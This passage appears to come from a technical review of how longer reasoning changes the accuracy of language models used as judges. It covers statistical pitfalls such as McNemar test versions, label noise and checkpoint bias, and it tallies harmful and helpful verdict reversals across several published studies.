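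When there are few reversals, the choice of McNemar test version can change the result. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 simulated settings. They advise against the traditional "exact" version, which is so conservative that it misses real effects. They prefer the mid-p version, whose false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in those settings. For 16 changes in one direction and 6 in the other, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.053 and the mid-p version gives 0.035, so only the mid-p result is below the usual 0.05 threshold.

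The total number of changes is, by itself, a poor measure of harm. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with versions that store some of its numbers less precisely to save memory. Two of these versions changed between right and wrong on 8.7% and 9.0% of test items. Gains and losses balanced in the first version, but in the second, losses outnumbered gains enough to cut accuracy by 0.8 points, a drop that the statistical test clearly detected.

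The reverse mistake is to read a non-significant result as evidence that reasoning changes nothing. If reasoning turns 150 right verdicts wrong and 150 wrong verdicts right in a set of 1,000, the test statistic is zero even though 30% of the verdicts changed. Only a comparison with the repeat-run baseline can show whether those 300 changes are more than noise.

McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent. Ten traces on one question don't count as ten independent items, because some questions are much more prone to reversals than others. When Zhou, Rong and Lin sampled eight traces for each of 367 maths problems, the number of lost answers per problem varied 2.6 times as much as it would have if every problem carried the same risk. A researcher with repeated traces should therefore calculate uncertainty across questions rather than traces.

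### Wrong labels and missing verdicts

A wrong label on a two-option item makes a helpful reversal look harmful, and vice versa. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at random for the judge with 40 harmful and 60 helpful reversals. Then 36 of the harmful reversals still look harmful, but so do 6 of the helpful ones. The researcher counts 42 losses and 58 gains, so the net gain shrinks from 20 to 16. The apparent rescue rate falls by a larger proportion, from 30% to 22%, because many of the early verdicts that look wrong were right.

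The distortion is worst for a good judge. If a judge makes 5 harmful reversals and 50 helpful ones, the same 10% error rate leaves about 4.5 real harmful reversals in the count and adds 5 false ones. More than half of the apparent harmful reversals would then be cases where the judge corrected itself and the label was wrong. Real label errors also tend to fall on difficult or ambiguous items, where judges change their verdicts most often. It is therefore worth having someone recheck the labels on the reversed items, which is far less work than rechecking the whole set. The recheck should include helpful reversals, since correcting only the harmful ones would bias the comparison.

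Missing verdicts cause a similar error. If an unreadable early verdict is scored as wrong, a right final verdict looks as if the judge corrected itself. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes where both answers are readable from changes where one isn't. In its tests of models revising their own answers, nearly all of the swing between apparent gains and losses came from changes with an unreadable answer. Zhang also scores missing answers as wrong, which could explain part of the smaller Llama's 25-point gain.

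In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24% of Gemini's responses as a judge had no readable verdict, mostly because they hit the token limit first. Forcing the judge to fill in a fixed form nearly eliminated these failures. Where that isn't possible, "no verdict" should have its own row and column in the table of outcomes.

### Right at some checkpoint

Cutting a trace at several points gives several early verdicts. Counting a reversal whenever at least one of them was right and the final one was wrong is misleading, because it treats lucky guesses as verdicts the judge held and then abandoned. Suppose a judge guesses "correct" or "incorrect" at random at five checkpoints and again at the end. The chance that all five early guesses are wrong is 1 in 32, so at least one is right on about 97% of items. The final guess is wrong on half of those, so this method would count about 48% of all items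 as reversals.

With a single checkpoint chosen in advance, the guessing judge would change from right to wrong in 25% of cases and from wrong to right in another 25%. Adding checkpoints raises the right-to-wrong figure towards 50%. Requiring the right verdict at two checkpoints in a row lowers it, but with five checkpoints it is still about 30%.

The bias is a serious problem for judges, which usually choose between two options, but it is much weaker for open-ended maths, where a random guess is rarely right. Datta and colleagues found brief answer flips in problem-solving traces. Such flips would increase the bias, because each one is another chance to land briefly on the right answer.

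The simplest remedy is to fix the checkpoint, for example halfway through the trace, before looking at the results and count changes in both directions from there. A researcher who wants to start from a right verdict can use one forced verdict to choose the checkpoint, but then needs to compare new forced verdicts with fresh continuations from it. If the judge were guessing, both sets would be right half the time, and the apparent loss would disappear.

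### Stopping at the first right verdict

Researchers sometimes calculate how accurate a model would be if it stopped as soon as it reached the right answer. Only an oracle, a procedure that already has the right answer, could stop it there, and anyone with an oracle wouldn't need the judge.

The calculation can still give an upper bound. The oracle stops at a right verdict whenever one is available, so no stopping rule that picks among the same checkpoints can do better. When Zhou, Rong and Lin let an oracle stop each maths trace at its best checkpoint, accuracy rose by 1.8 points for a small reasoning model and by 2.5 points for a larger one. For the small model, they also tried 44 versions of stopping rules that don't use the correct answer, and none both improved accuracy and used fewer tokens.

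For two-option verdicts, the bound may be too high to be informative. The guessing judge has six chances to be right (five checkpoints and the final verdict), so an oracle would give it 98.4% accuracy when its true accuracy is 50%.

Letting a model revise only its wrong answers gives it the same advantage. Yang and colleagues show that accuracy then approaches 100%, because h is zero and every round corrects a few more errors. The judge with 80% early accuracy and a 30% rescue rate would reach 96.6% after five rounds, instead of levelling off at 85.7%. In the GPT-4 experiment that Reitich analysed, a version that revised only the wrong answers rose from 191 right to 195, while the ordinary version fell to 183. The rise to 195 shows that GPT-4 could fix some of its errors when someone else had found them.

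## Do judges become more or less accurate overall when they reason longer?

Longer reasoning makes some judges more accurate and others less. The effect depends largely on how accurate the judge is without it, whether the judge can see the right answer, and whether the comparison is between no reasoning and some reasoning or between shorter and longer reasoning.

### Ten tokens against 8,192

Laddha and colleagues made the widest comparison of a short and a long reasoning budget. They tested 16 judges with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, a rough measure of model size. A stronger and a weaker model each answered 32,412 questions in maths, school science and "general" tasks, which test common sense or resistance to popular misconceptions. Every judge marked both sets of answers, giving 64,824 judgments per setting.

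Of the thirteen judges that could give a verdict at both budgets, six were more accurate overall with 10 tokens and seven with 8,192. Longer reasoning lowered a judge's accuracy by at most 3.1 points and raised it by as much as 22.4. The largest gain was for a Llama model with one billion parameters, which was 43% accurate with 10 tokens, below chance. For the median judge, Qwen3-4B, the difference was a quarter of a point.

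Microsoft's Phi-4 was the most accurate judge at 10 tokens, with 89.55%, but it fell to 87.17% at 8,192 tokens, where six other judges beat it. Random sampling and missing verdicts can't explain the fall, because Phi-4 ran at temperature 0 both times and nearly always gave a readable verdict. Given these two accuracies, harmful reversals must make up at least 2.38% of all items, the size of the fall, and at most 12.83%, the share Phi-4 got wrong at 8,192 tokens. That is about 1,540 to 8,320 verdicts, or 2.7 to 14.3% of those that were right at first. The same accuracies are consistent with any rescue rate from 0 to 100%.

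More than 90% of Phi-4's fall in accuracy comes from one collection, GSM-Plus, which consists of school maths problems that researchers made trickier, for example by changing the numbers or turning them into fractions. Phi-4's accuracy dropped from 96.98% to 90.32% on GSM-Plus and changed by no more than 1.3 points on any other collection. GSM-Plus strongly affects the total because it supplies a third of all the items. If the eight collections counted equally, Phi-4 would have lost 1.2 points instead of 2.4. The overall losses of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B also come almost entirely from GSM-Plus.

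Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell even more on these problems, from 96.01% to 85.50%. Between 11 and 15% of its correct verdicts must have become wrong. This range is narrow because the judge had few wrong verdicts that could have become correct.

Some of the largest gains from reasoning came where a judge's quick verdicts were less accurate than marking every answer "correct" would have been. Among judges that started out better than a coin toss, Qwen2.5-7B made the largest gain on a single collection. Reasoning raised its accuracy on easy science questions from 61% to 86%, but marking everything "correct" would have scored about 85%. Qwen3-4B made a gain of similar size on WinoGrande, where the student has to work out which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. Its accuracy rose from 71.43% to 94.55%, so reasoning must have corrected at least 81% of its wrong verdicts. The two students answered about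 73% of these questions correctly, so marking everything "correct" would have been slightly more accurate than Qwen3-4B's quick verdicts.

### Subject matter or starting accuracy?

Laddha and colleagues argue that whether reasoning helps depends on the kind of task. On maths, 8 of the 13 judges did better with the short budget, while on general tasks 8 of 13 did better with the long one. They reason that checking a maths answer only requires matching a number or a symbol, so longer reasoning adds little, whereas common-sense questions are hard to settle in ten tokens. They also point out that longer reasoning can make the same judge worse on one kind of task and better on the other, which can't be explained by dividing judges into good and bad reasoners.

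The table gives each judge's accuracy, averaged over the three maths collections and the three general ones:

| Judge | Maths, 10 tokens | Maths, 8,192 | General, 10 tokens | General, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6% | 94.1% | 74.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.4% | 93.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9% | 94.4% | 58.7% | 80.5% |
| Phi-4 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 86.5% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 93.6% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
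| Phi-4-mini | 95.6% | 95.1% | 83.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.5% | 86.0% | 58.6% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 92.0% | 83.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.3% | 91.9% | 80.9% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6% | 88.3% | 79.6% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.3% | 89.2% | 62.1% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.6% | 86.7% | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% | 67.0% | 47.2% | 63.3% |

Starting accuracy explains the maths results as well as subject matter does. All eight judges that lost accuracy on maths started above 94%, and all five that gained started below 90%. On general tasks, all six judges that started below 79% gained, but only two of the seven that started higher did. If harmful and rescue rates were fixed, this pattern would appear in any subject.

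The judges clearly don't all have the same harmful rate and rescue rate on maths. If they did, the break-even point would lie between 89.3 and 94.1%, and reasoning would be 8 to 16 times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to spoil a right one. But Qwen2.5-3B started above that range and ended well below it, so it must have been unusually prone to harmful reversals.

Comparing judges with similar starting accuracy is a rough way to separate the two explanations. Among those that started between 80 and 90%, both of the two judges on maths gained, but only two of the six on general tasks did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if maths were the subject where reasoning does harm, though eight cases are too few to settle the matter.

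Scores on the general tasks may also have an artificial ceiling. On HellaSwag, where the student picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B all scored between 79.2 and 79.7% at both budgets. Faults in the answer key, or in the program that reads the students' answers, could produce this pattern, and more reasoning could then not raise the scores much further. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense the task requires. But the judges could see which option was right, and it would be odd for a lack of common sense to stop three of them at almost the same level, with and without reasoning.

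### What the short verdict had going for it

The judges had the same reference answer as the scoring program, so a judge that only compared the student's answer with it was doing almost the same thing as the program. Reasoning could help with awkward cases, such as two ways of writing the same fraction, but it could also lead the judge to reject an answer that plainly matched.

The prompts differed too, although both included an instruction to consider only the student's final answer. For Phi-4, Llama and Qwen2.5, the prompt and the budget were the only differences. The five Qwen3 judges also ran at a higher temperature with the long budget, so random sampling may explain some of their changes.

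The results also don't show how long the reasoning must be before accuracy falls. Laddha and colleagues tested no budgets between 10 and 8,192 tokens, and they suggest trying 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096. Accuracy might decline steadily as the reasoning gets longer, or it might peak after a paragraph and then fall. A judge may also use far fewer than 8,192 tokens on a simple task, such as explaining why 42 equals 42.

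Training a model to reason doesn't remove the advantage of a quick verdict in this setting. Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, versions of Phi-4 that always think before they answer, scored 88.24% and 88.75%. Both did better than the ordinary Phi-4 with a long token budget, but neither matched the 89.55% it scored with ten tokens.

### Judging without the answer

Reasoning can contribute much more when judges have no reference answer, which is often the case. Jayarao and colleagues gave three small Qwen3 judges pairs of answers from RewardBench, showing each pair in both orders. The basic prompt contained only the question and the two answers, and was the same with reasoning on or off. The sampling settings were similar, with a temperature of 0.6 with reasoning and 0.7 without.

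All three judges improved in all four categories, though some of the gains were tiny. The results for the largest, Qwen3-4B, show where reasoning mattered:

| RewardBench category | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.11% | 96.09% | +0.98 |
| Chat Hard (deliberately tricky) | 60.09% | 78.78% | +18.69 |
| Safety | 84.19% | 87.70% | +3.51 |
| Reasoning (maths and code) | 77.06% | 96.08% | +19.02 |

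Reasoning helped most where the judge had been least accurate. On ordinary chat, the judge was already right 95% of the time, and reasoning added one point. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved by 19 points on maths and code but stayed below 50% on tricky chat and on safety, so longer reasoning evidently can't make up for every weakness in the model.

Giving a judge a reference answer produced part of the accuracy gain that reasoning did. When Jayarao and colleagues gave the non-reasoning Qwen3-4B an answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare against, its accuracy on maths and code rose from 77.06% to 85.65%, nearly half of the gain from reasoning. On tricky chat it rose from 60.09% to 70.34%, more than half of the gain. The reference answers weren't guaranteed to be correct, so verified ones might have closed more of the gap. They didn't test a reasoning judge with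 a reference, so it's unknown from this study whether reasoning still helps once the judge can see an answer.

For safety, a written checklist worked better than reasoning. Qwen3-4B scored 95.34% with reasoning off and a prompt that spelled out what counts as a good refusal, compared with 87.70% with reasoning on and no checklist. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which consists of applying a policy, and a judge that doesn't know the policy can't work it out by reasoning longer.

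Finding the mistake in a long solution is a harder test of a judge. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested judges on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to maths problems. For each solution, the judge must find the first faulty step or decide that there is none. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and drops for both missed errors and false alarms. A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 75.5 in a single pass, while Qwen2.5-72B, a non-reasoning model more than twice its size, scored 61.2.

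The researchers then made the reasoning judges spend more tokens in two ways. One was to run the judge eight times and take a majority vote. The other was to have it examine each step of the solution in a separate trace, with the earlier steps as context. These solutions have about seven and a half steps on average, so the two methods cost roughly the same:

| Judge | One pass | Vote over eight passes | Each step separately | Both |
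|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

The paper concludes that judges improve steadily as they generate more reasoning tokens, but the extra tokens come from additional traces, not from making one trace longer. A vote can cancel out bad reasoning that appears in only one or two of the eight traces. When a single trace goes wrong, there is no vote to correct it, so these gains don't show that a judge should think longer before giving its verdict.

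Even the step-by-step method lowered scores where the judge was already good. On solutions to GSM8K problems, the easiest of the four sources, the R1-distilled judge's score fell from 83.9 to 80.3. False alarms may be the reason. If a judge wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it will object to at least one step in about 15% of flawless eight-step solutions. Consistent with this, the paper finds that step-by-step judges were stricter than judges that assessed a solution as a whole. Voting on each step raised the GSM8K score to 86.6.

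### From some reasoning to more

Most of these comparisons are between little or no reasoning and a full trace. There is less evidence on lengthening an existing trace, and the gains are much smaller.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 recordings of AI agents operating computers and phones. Each judge had to decide whether the agent completed its task, based on the last few screenshots and a written log of the agent's thoughts and actions. At least three people reviewed each recording or settled a disagreement about it, so the labeling was unusually careful.

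OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right 88.99% of the time at medium reasoning effort, 89.50% at high and 90.36% at the highest setting. The rise from medium to the highest setting is a net gain of only 14 correct verdicts. Sun and colleagues also found that rerunning a judge on the same input, at a temperature of 0.7, changed 6 to 9% of its verdicts, and that GPT-5.5 was the most consistent of the judges they tested this way. If about 6% of its verdicts, or 61, changed between medium and the highest effort, McNemar's statistic would be 14²/61, or 3.2. That is below the 3.84 threshold for statistical significance, so the gain could be real, but chance can't be ruled out from these totals.

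They compared four other judges at two settings each:

| Judge | Settings compared | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Thinking off and on | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Thinking off and on | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Very high and maximum effort | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very high and maximum effort | 0.39 |

Sun and colleagues infer that thinking helps weak judges most and the best judges hardly at all. The two Qwen judges fit this pattern, since the larger one started out more accurate and gained less. The Claude results are weaker evidence because both models already reasoned at length in the lower setting. Their small gains may reflect diminishing returns from longer reasoning rather than the judges' strength.

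A second test separates the first stretch of reasoning from what follows. Islam and Song (2026), in *PLAYLISTEVAL*, asked judges to compare two answers about collections of roughly 100 hours of video. The worse answer differs from the better one only in things that can be seen, such as a colour or a gesture. Software selects 128 frames for the judge to look at. They varied the reasoning setting for one judge, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, on 630 pairs:

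| Reasoning setting | Average output tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 364 | 51.7% |
| Low | 1,035 | 59.2% |
| Medium | 1,447 | 59.5% |
| High | 1,948 | 59.7% |

The first 670 or so extra tokens raised the judge's accuracy from near chance to 59.2%. The next 900 added half a percentage point, or about three pairs. Accuracy levelled off while the judge was still wrong on about four pairs in ten, so there were still plenty of wrong verdicts to correct. The totals are consistent either with reasoning no longer changing the judge's verdicts or with harmful and helpful reversals cancelling out.

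Islam and Song think the judge lacked the evidence it needed. When they limited the search to the two video segments that contained the answer, its accuracy rose to 63.9%, a larger gain than from any increase in reasoning beyond the low setting. They also examined 100 pairs that their four strongest judges got wrong. In 61% of them, the software had never retrieved the deciding moment, and in another 15% it had found the right clip but picked the wrong frames from it. Faulty reasoning caused the error in only 16%.

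This fits the finding by Chan and colleagues that existing judges don't automatically improve when they reason for longer, although training can change that. None of these tests shows a clear drop in overall accuracy from extending a reasoning trace already under way. But they suggest that a developer who pays for the highest reasoning setting will gain little accuracy unless the judge has been trained to use the extra reasoning.

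### When an explanation makes scores less precise

Reasoning can also lower accuracy without the judge ever abandoning a correct verdict, because of how many systems extract a numerical score from the judge. Before a model writes "7", it assigns a probability to each possible score. The usual method keeps only the most likely score, but a system can instead average all the scores, weighted by their probabilities.

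Suppose a judge scores two answers separately from 1 to 9. For answer A, it gives a 60% chance to 7 and a 40% chance to 8. For answer B, it gives 60% to 7 and 40% to 6. Taking the most likely score gives 7 for both, which is a tie. Taking the weighted average gives 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B, so A wins. If the judge writes an explanation first and then gives 7 a 100% chance for each answer, both methods give a tie.

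In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for scores either directly or after a brief explanation. When the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, judges were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time, the spread of its probabilities was less than half as wide after an explanation.

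How one reads the score changes the apparent cost of reasoning. With answers scored one at a time on RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B had these results:

| Method of reading the score | No explanation | Brief explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest score | 72.2% | 69.6% | −2.6 |
| Weighted average | 79.3% | 72.7% | −6.6 |

A tie counts as half a right verdict, so some of the 6.6-point loss comes from clear preferences turning into ties. The loss is therefore not a count of right verdicts turning wrong.

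When judges had to pick the better of two answers instead of scoring them, the small models were much less accurate without an explanation. The accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate without an explanation on RewardBench, at 90.5% against 88.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers is harder than scoring them, so a weak judge gains more from working through the comparison than it loses in precision. Their judges wrote only brief explanations and weren't trained to reason at length, so these results don't apply directly to a model like Qwen3 in thinking mode.

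Laddha and colleagues compared reasoning models with an ordinary one on scoring tasks, and the outcome depended on whose scores they used as the standard. For conversations from MT-Bench, they measured how closely each judge's ranking matched that of two much larger models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Phi-4-Reasoning scored 0.57 and plain Phi-4 only 0.21. For summaries of news articles, where the standard was human ratings, plain Phi-4 did better, with 0.52 against 0.48. The reasoning model might be better at assessing conversations, or its scoring might simply resemble that of the large models, at least one of which is also a reasoning model. The result for summaries is firmer because it is based on 1,600 summaries, compared with only 80 conversations.

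### One model, opposite results

Two of these studies tested Qwen3-4B and got opposite results. When the model could see a reference, reasoning lowered its accuracy on maths by 2.5 points. Without a reference, reasoning raised its accuracy on the maths and code in RewardBench by 19 points. Its starting accuracy was 96.6% in the first case and 77.1% in the second, so it had far more room to improve in the second. These figures don't establish that starting accuracy explains the whole difference, or that the model reasoned equally well both times.

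Qwen3-4B must have changed correct early verdicts to wrong ones at a higher rate on GSM-Plus than on RewardBench's maths and code questions, even though it could see the answer on GSM-Plus. On the RewardBench questions, only 3.92% of its final verdicts were wrong, so at most 5.1% of its correct early verdicts can have turned wrong. On GSM-Plus, its accuracy fell from 97.74% to 91.59%, so at least 6.3% of its correct early verdicts must have turned wrong.

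Several differences between the tests could account for this. On GSM-Plus, the judge marked one answer against a reference, while on RewardBench it chose between two answers, and comparing them may make it easier to stay with the right one. GSM-Plus's altered problems may also mislead a judge that tries to solve them again. Some of the references may be wrong, in which case part of the apparent harm is the judge correctly disagreeing with them. Running Qwen3-4B on the same GSM-Plus answers with and without the reference, and with reasoning on and off, would show how much the reference matters. Rechecking the labels on the verdicts that changed would show how much of the apparent harm is real.

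## How often does a right verdict turn wrong, compared with the reverse?

In the few judge studies that count both directions, reasoning changes more verdicts from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The ratio ranges from nearly ten corrections per harmful reversal on maths and code to about one on cases that a judge had labelled hard. On the easier material, about 2% of right early verdicts turn wrong, compared with about 18% on JudgeBench, where the wrong answers are subtle.

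### One judge with two modes

The most detailed counts come from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to pick the better of two answers in two modes. In the fast mode, the judge's first token is its verdict, "A" or "B". In the slow mode, the software adds the word "tie" after the prompt, which defines "tie" as the reply for a judge that can't decide immediately, so the model reasons before choosing. The slow mode's input doesn't include the fast verdict, so the reasoning can't defend or revise it. With the larger model, a fast verdict takes about a tenth of a second and a slow one takes 27 seconds.

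The larger judge made 14,632 judgments in each mode on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The paper contains two conflicting sets of counts. A table of the four outcomes gives 671 helpful reversals on RewardBench and 180 on JudgeBench, while an analysis of how many fast errors the slow mode could fix gives 436 and 135. Both give 952 on RM-Bench.

The second set of figures is more believable. In the first, the slow mode was wrong on 28.1% of the JudgeBench items that the fast mode got right, and on 27.9% of all items. If so, a right fast verdict would be no sign that an item was easy. RewardBench has the same odd pattern, with 7.7% and 7.9%. Two modes of one model usually get the same questions wrong, as they do on RM-Bench, where the figures are 5.2% and 12.0%. Matching fast verdicts with slow verdicts from different items would produce the pattern on JudgeBench and RewardBench.

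The second set doesn't include harmful reversals, but the accuracies supply them. On JudgeBench, the judge had 456 right verdicts in fast mode and 507 in slow mode, a net gain of 51. With 135 helpful reversals, there must have been 84 harmful ones. The same subtraction gives approximate figures for the other two collections:

| Collection | Judgments | Harmful reversals | Helpful reversals | h | r |
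|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 5,970 | about 170 | 436 | 3.3% | 58% |
| RM-Bench | 7,962 | about 320 | 952 | 5.0% | 61% |
| JudgeBench | 700 | 84 | 135 | 18.4% | 55% |

Reasoning corrects this judge's wrong verdicts at nearly the same rate on both collections, but it turns right verdicts wrong at more than five times the rate on JudgeBench as on RewardBench, because JudgeBench's questions are harder. Reasoning still raises accuracy on JudgeBench because the judge starts at only 65% and has many wrong verdicts to correct.

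The net gain on JudgeBench is unlikely to be due to chance. McNemar's statistic is 51²/219, or 11.9. The 700 judgments are exactly twice the number of pairs in the collection, so the judge probably saw each pair in both orders. Even if the second order added no information, the statistic would be 5.9, still above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84.

### Lucky guesses among the right verdicts

Many of the right verdicts that turned wrong may have been guesses. If the fast judge either knows which answer is better or guesses with even odds, its 244 wrong verdicts on JudgeBench were all unlucky guesses, and about 244 of its 456 right verdicts were lucky ones. Reasoning left 45% of the unlucky guesses wrong. If it did equally badly on the lucky guesses, about 109 of them would turn wrong, more than the 84 right verdicts that did.

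This model is too simple, because a judge can also be wrong for a reason, such as a preference for the longer answer. But it shows that 84 harmful reversals could occur even if the judge never abandoned a verdict it had good grounds for. Testing whether it did requires measuring how firmly the judge held its early verdict.

### Confident verdicts rarely turn wrong

Wu and colleagues have such a measure because they also built a hybrid that keeps the fast verdict when the judge is confident and reasons otherwise. Its two confidence signals are the gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B" and how little probability goes to any other token. The judge reasons only if both signals are below a threshold.

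On JudgeBench, the larger judge's accuracy rose from 65.1% to 72.4% when it always reasoned, and to 73.0% with the hybrid, which keeps some of the fast verdicts. The hybrid can only score higher if some of the fast verdicts it keeps are right and would have turned wrong with reasoning. Wu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the judge sometimes overthinks in slow mode.

The effect is tiny, however. The hybrid kept just 59 fast verdicts on JudgeBench, and its lead over constant reasoning is four verdicts. Of the 59, 55 were right, and the slow mode got the other four wrong as well. There were no rescues to lose, so the lead means that reasoning had spoiled 4 of the 55. The same arithmetic works for all three collections:

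| Collection | Fast verdicts kept | Right | Reasoning would have spoiled | Reasoning would have rescued | Net effect of keeping them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,768 | 2,700 | 23 | 18 | +5 |
| RM-Bench | 2,860 | 2,718 | 19 | 46 | −27 |
| JudgeBench | 59 | 55 | 4 | 0 | +4 |

These figures assume that the hybrid used the same reasoned verdicts as the run that always reasoned. Four changes in one direction are weak evidence, since four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. The smaller judge's hybrid lost one verdict on JudgeBench instead of gaining four. With only one confidence signal, the larger judge's hybrid gained seven verdicts using the first signal and lost six using the second.

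In the combined figures, reasoning would have reversed 46 (0.8%) of the 5,473 right verdicts that the hybrid kept without reasoning. It reversed about 8% of the right verdicts that the judge was unsure of. On JudgeBench, roughly 80 of the 84 harmful reversals were in this unsure group, and the hybrid can't prevent them because it reasons whenever the judge is unsure.

A confidence rule therefore reduces computation more reliably than it preserves right verdicts. The larger hybrid used 22.5% fewer tokens on average across the three collections and gave 18 fewer right verdicts out of 14,632.

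A similar experiment by Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, points the same way. Their judge, built from Qwen3-14B, writes a one-token verdict and can then see that verdict while it reconsiders. When it reconsidered every verdict, its accuracy rose on all three collections. When it kept its confident verdicts, it lost part of that gain:

| Collection | First verdict only | Confident verdicts kept | Always reconsidered |
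|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.5% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| RM-Bench | 74.8% | 81.9% | 84.2% |
| JudgeBench | 65.2% | 69.1% | 71.6% |

Reasoning would thus have corrected more of the confident verdicts than it would have made wrong. Over all items, corrections outnumbered new errors by 77 on RewardBench and by 1,233 on RM-Bench.

Training affects this balance. To stop the judge from repeating its first verdict, training gave it every pair twice, with the first verdict set to "A" once and "B" once, so half of its first verdicts were wrong. Under those conditions, changing verdicts raises accuracy as long as r, the share of wrong verdicts it corrects, is greater than h, the share of right verdicts it turns wrong. On RewardBench, where 90.5% of the judge's first verdicts are right, r has to be more than 9.5 times h.

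Zhu and colleagues also trained a version without the forced verdicts. Reconsidering raised its accuracy on JudgeBench from 62.9% to 74.2% but lowered it on RewardBench from 91.2% to 90.0%. The drop on RewardBench means that at least 1.3% of its correct first verdicts there turned wrong.

### Reasoning off and on, without special training

The best counts for general-purpose models, which developers often use as judges without training them for the job, come from Jayarao and colleagues. They report how often the thinking and non-thinking modes were both right on RewardBench, how often only one was, and how often neither was. The figures are consistent with the accuracy of Qwen3-4B.

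On maths and code, the judge was right only with reasoning in 16.58% of cases and only without it in 1.72%. Reasoning therefore turned about 2% of right verdicts wrong (the harmful rate). The share of wrong verdicts it corrected (the rescue rate) is less certain. The overlap figures imply that the judge was right 81% of the time without reasoning, but the paper's accuracy table gives 77%, so the rescue rate could be from 72 to 88%.

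On ordinary chat, where the judge had few wrong verdicts to correct, the harmful rate was also about 2%, but gains and losses were much closer. Only the reasoned verdict was right on 2.66% of items, and only the quick verdict was right on 1.82%. On the deliberately tricky chat questions, 22.53% of verdicts were right only with reasoning. About 3.8% were right only without it (the accuracy without reasoning minus the share that both modes got right), for a harmful rate of about 6%.

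Some of these changes are noise from random sampling. Noise could account for most of the changes on chat, where only 4.5% of verdicts switched between right and wrong, but it can't explain the lopsided result on maths and code.

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind, with three Qwen3 judges on three collections. They used a temperature of 0.6 and almost the same prompt with reasoning on and off. But even with reasoning off, the prompt asked for "a short explanation" before the verdict, so the early verdict came after a few sentences of comparison. If the judge switched from a right verdict to a wrong one in those sentences, the switch wouldn't count as a harmful reversal.

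They chart how often the two modes agree but don't state the shares in the text. They do report that choosing the better verdict whenever the modes disagree would beat using either mode throughout, and that this potential gain shrinks as the judge gets larger. The overall accuracies set some limits:

| Judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Harmful rate | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | at most 31% | at least 28% |
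| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | at most 16% | at least 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | at most 15% | at least 32% |

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues proves that some right verdicts turned wrong, at least for a closely related pair of models, which the accuracies alone don't prove. They trained a router, a small program that decides for each item whether to use the reasoning judge. In one test, the ordinary judge was Llama-3.1-8B, with 67.3% accuracy, and the reasoning judge was a version of the same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 79.9%. The router reached 80.9%. It could only beat the reasoning judge by using ordinary verdicts that were right where the reasoned ones were wrong, so such cases must make up at least 0.9% of all items. The true share could be much higher, because the router surely missed some of them.

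When Zhang and colleagues asked each Qwen3 judge whether it needed its reasoning mode for an item, it answered "yes" more than 99% of the time, so the answers were no help in deciding when to use that mode.

### Knowledge questions gain least

Unlike the gains on maths and coding, those that Zhang and colleagues found on safety and knowledge questions were small, and in some cases accuracy fell. The results that Wu and colleagues give for each part of JudgeBench put numbers on the difference:

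| JudgeBench domain | 4B, fast | 4B, slow | 8B, fast | 8B, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 63.6% | 58.0% | 62.6% | 61.9% |
| Reasoning | 66.8% | 77.0% | 58.6% | 77.6% |
| Maths | 75.4% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 82.1% |
| Coding | 65.5% | 70.2% | 67.9% | 81.0% |

Both judges became less accurate in only one domain, the knowledge questions, which are college-level multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and law. The smaller judge must have lost at least 9% of its right verdicts there. The larger judge's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Its overall gain on JudgeBench came mainly from the reasoning and coding questions.

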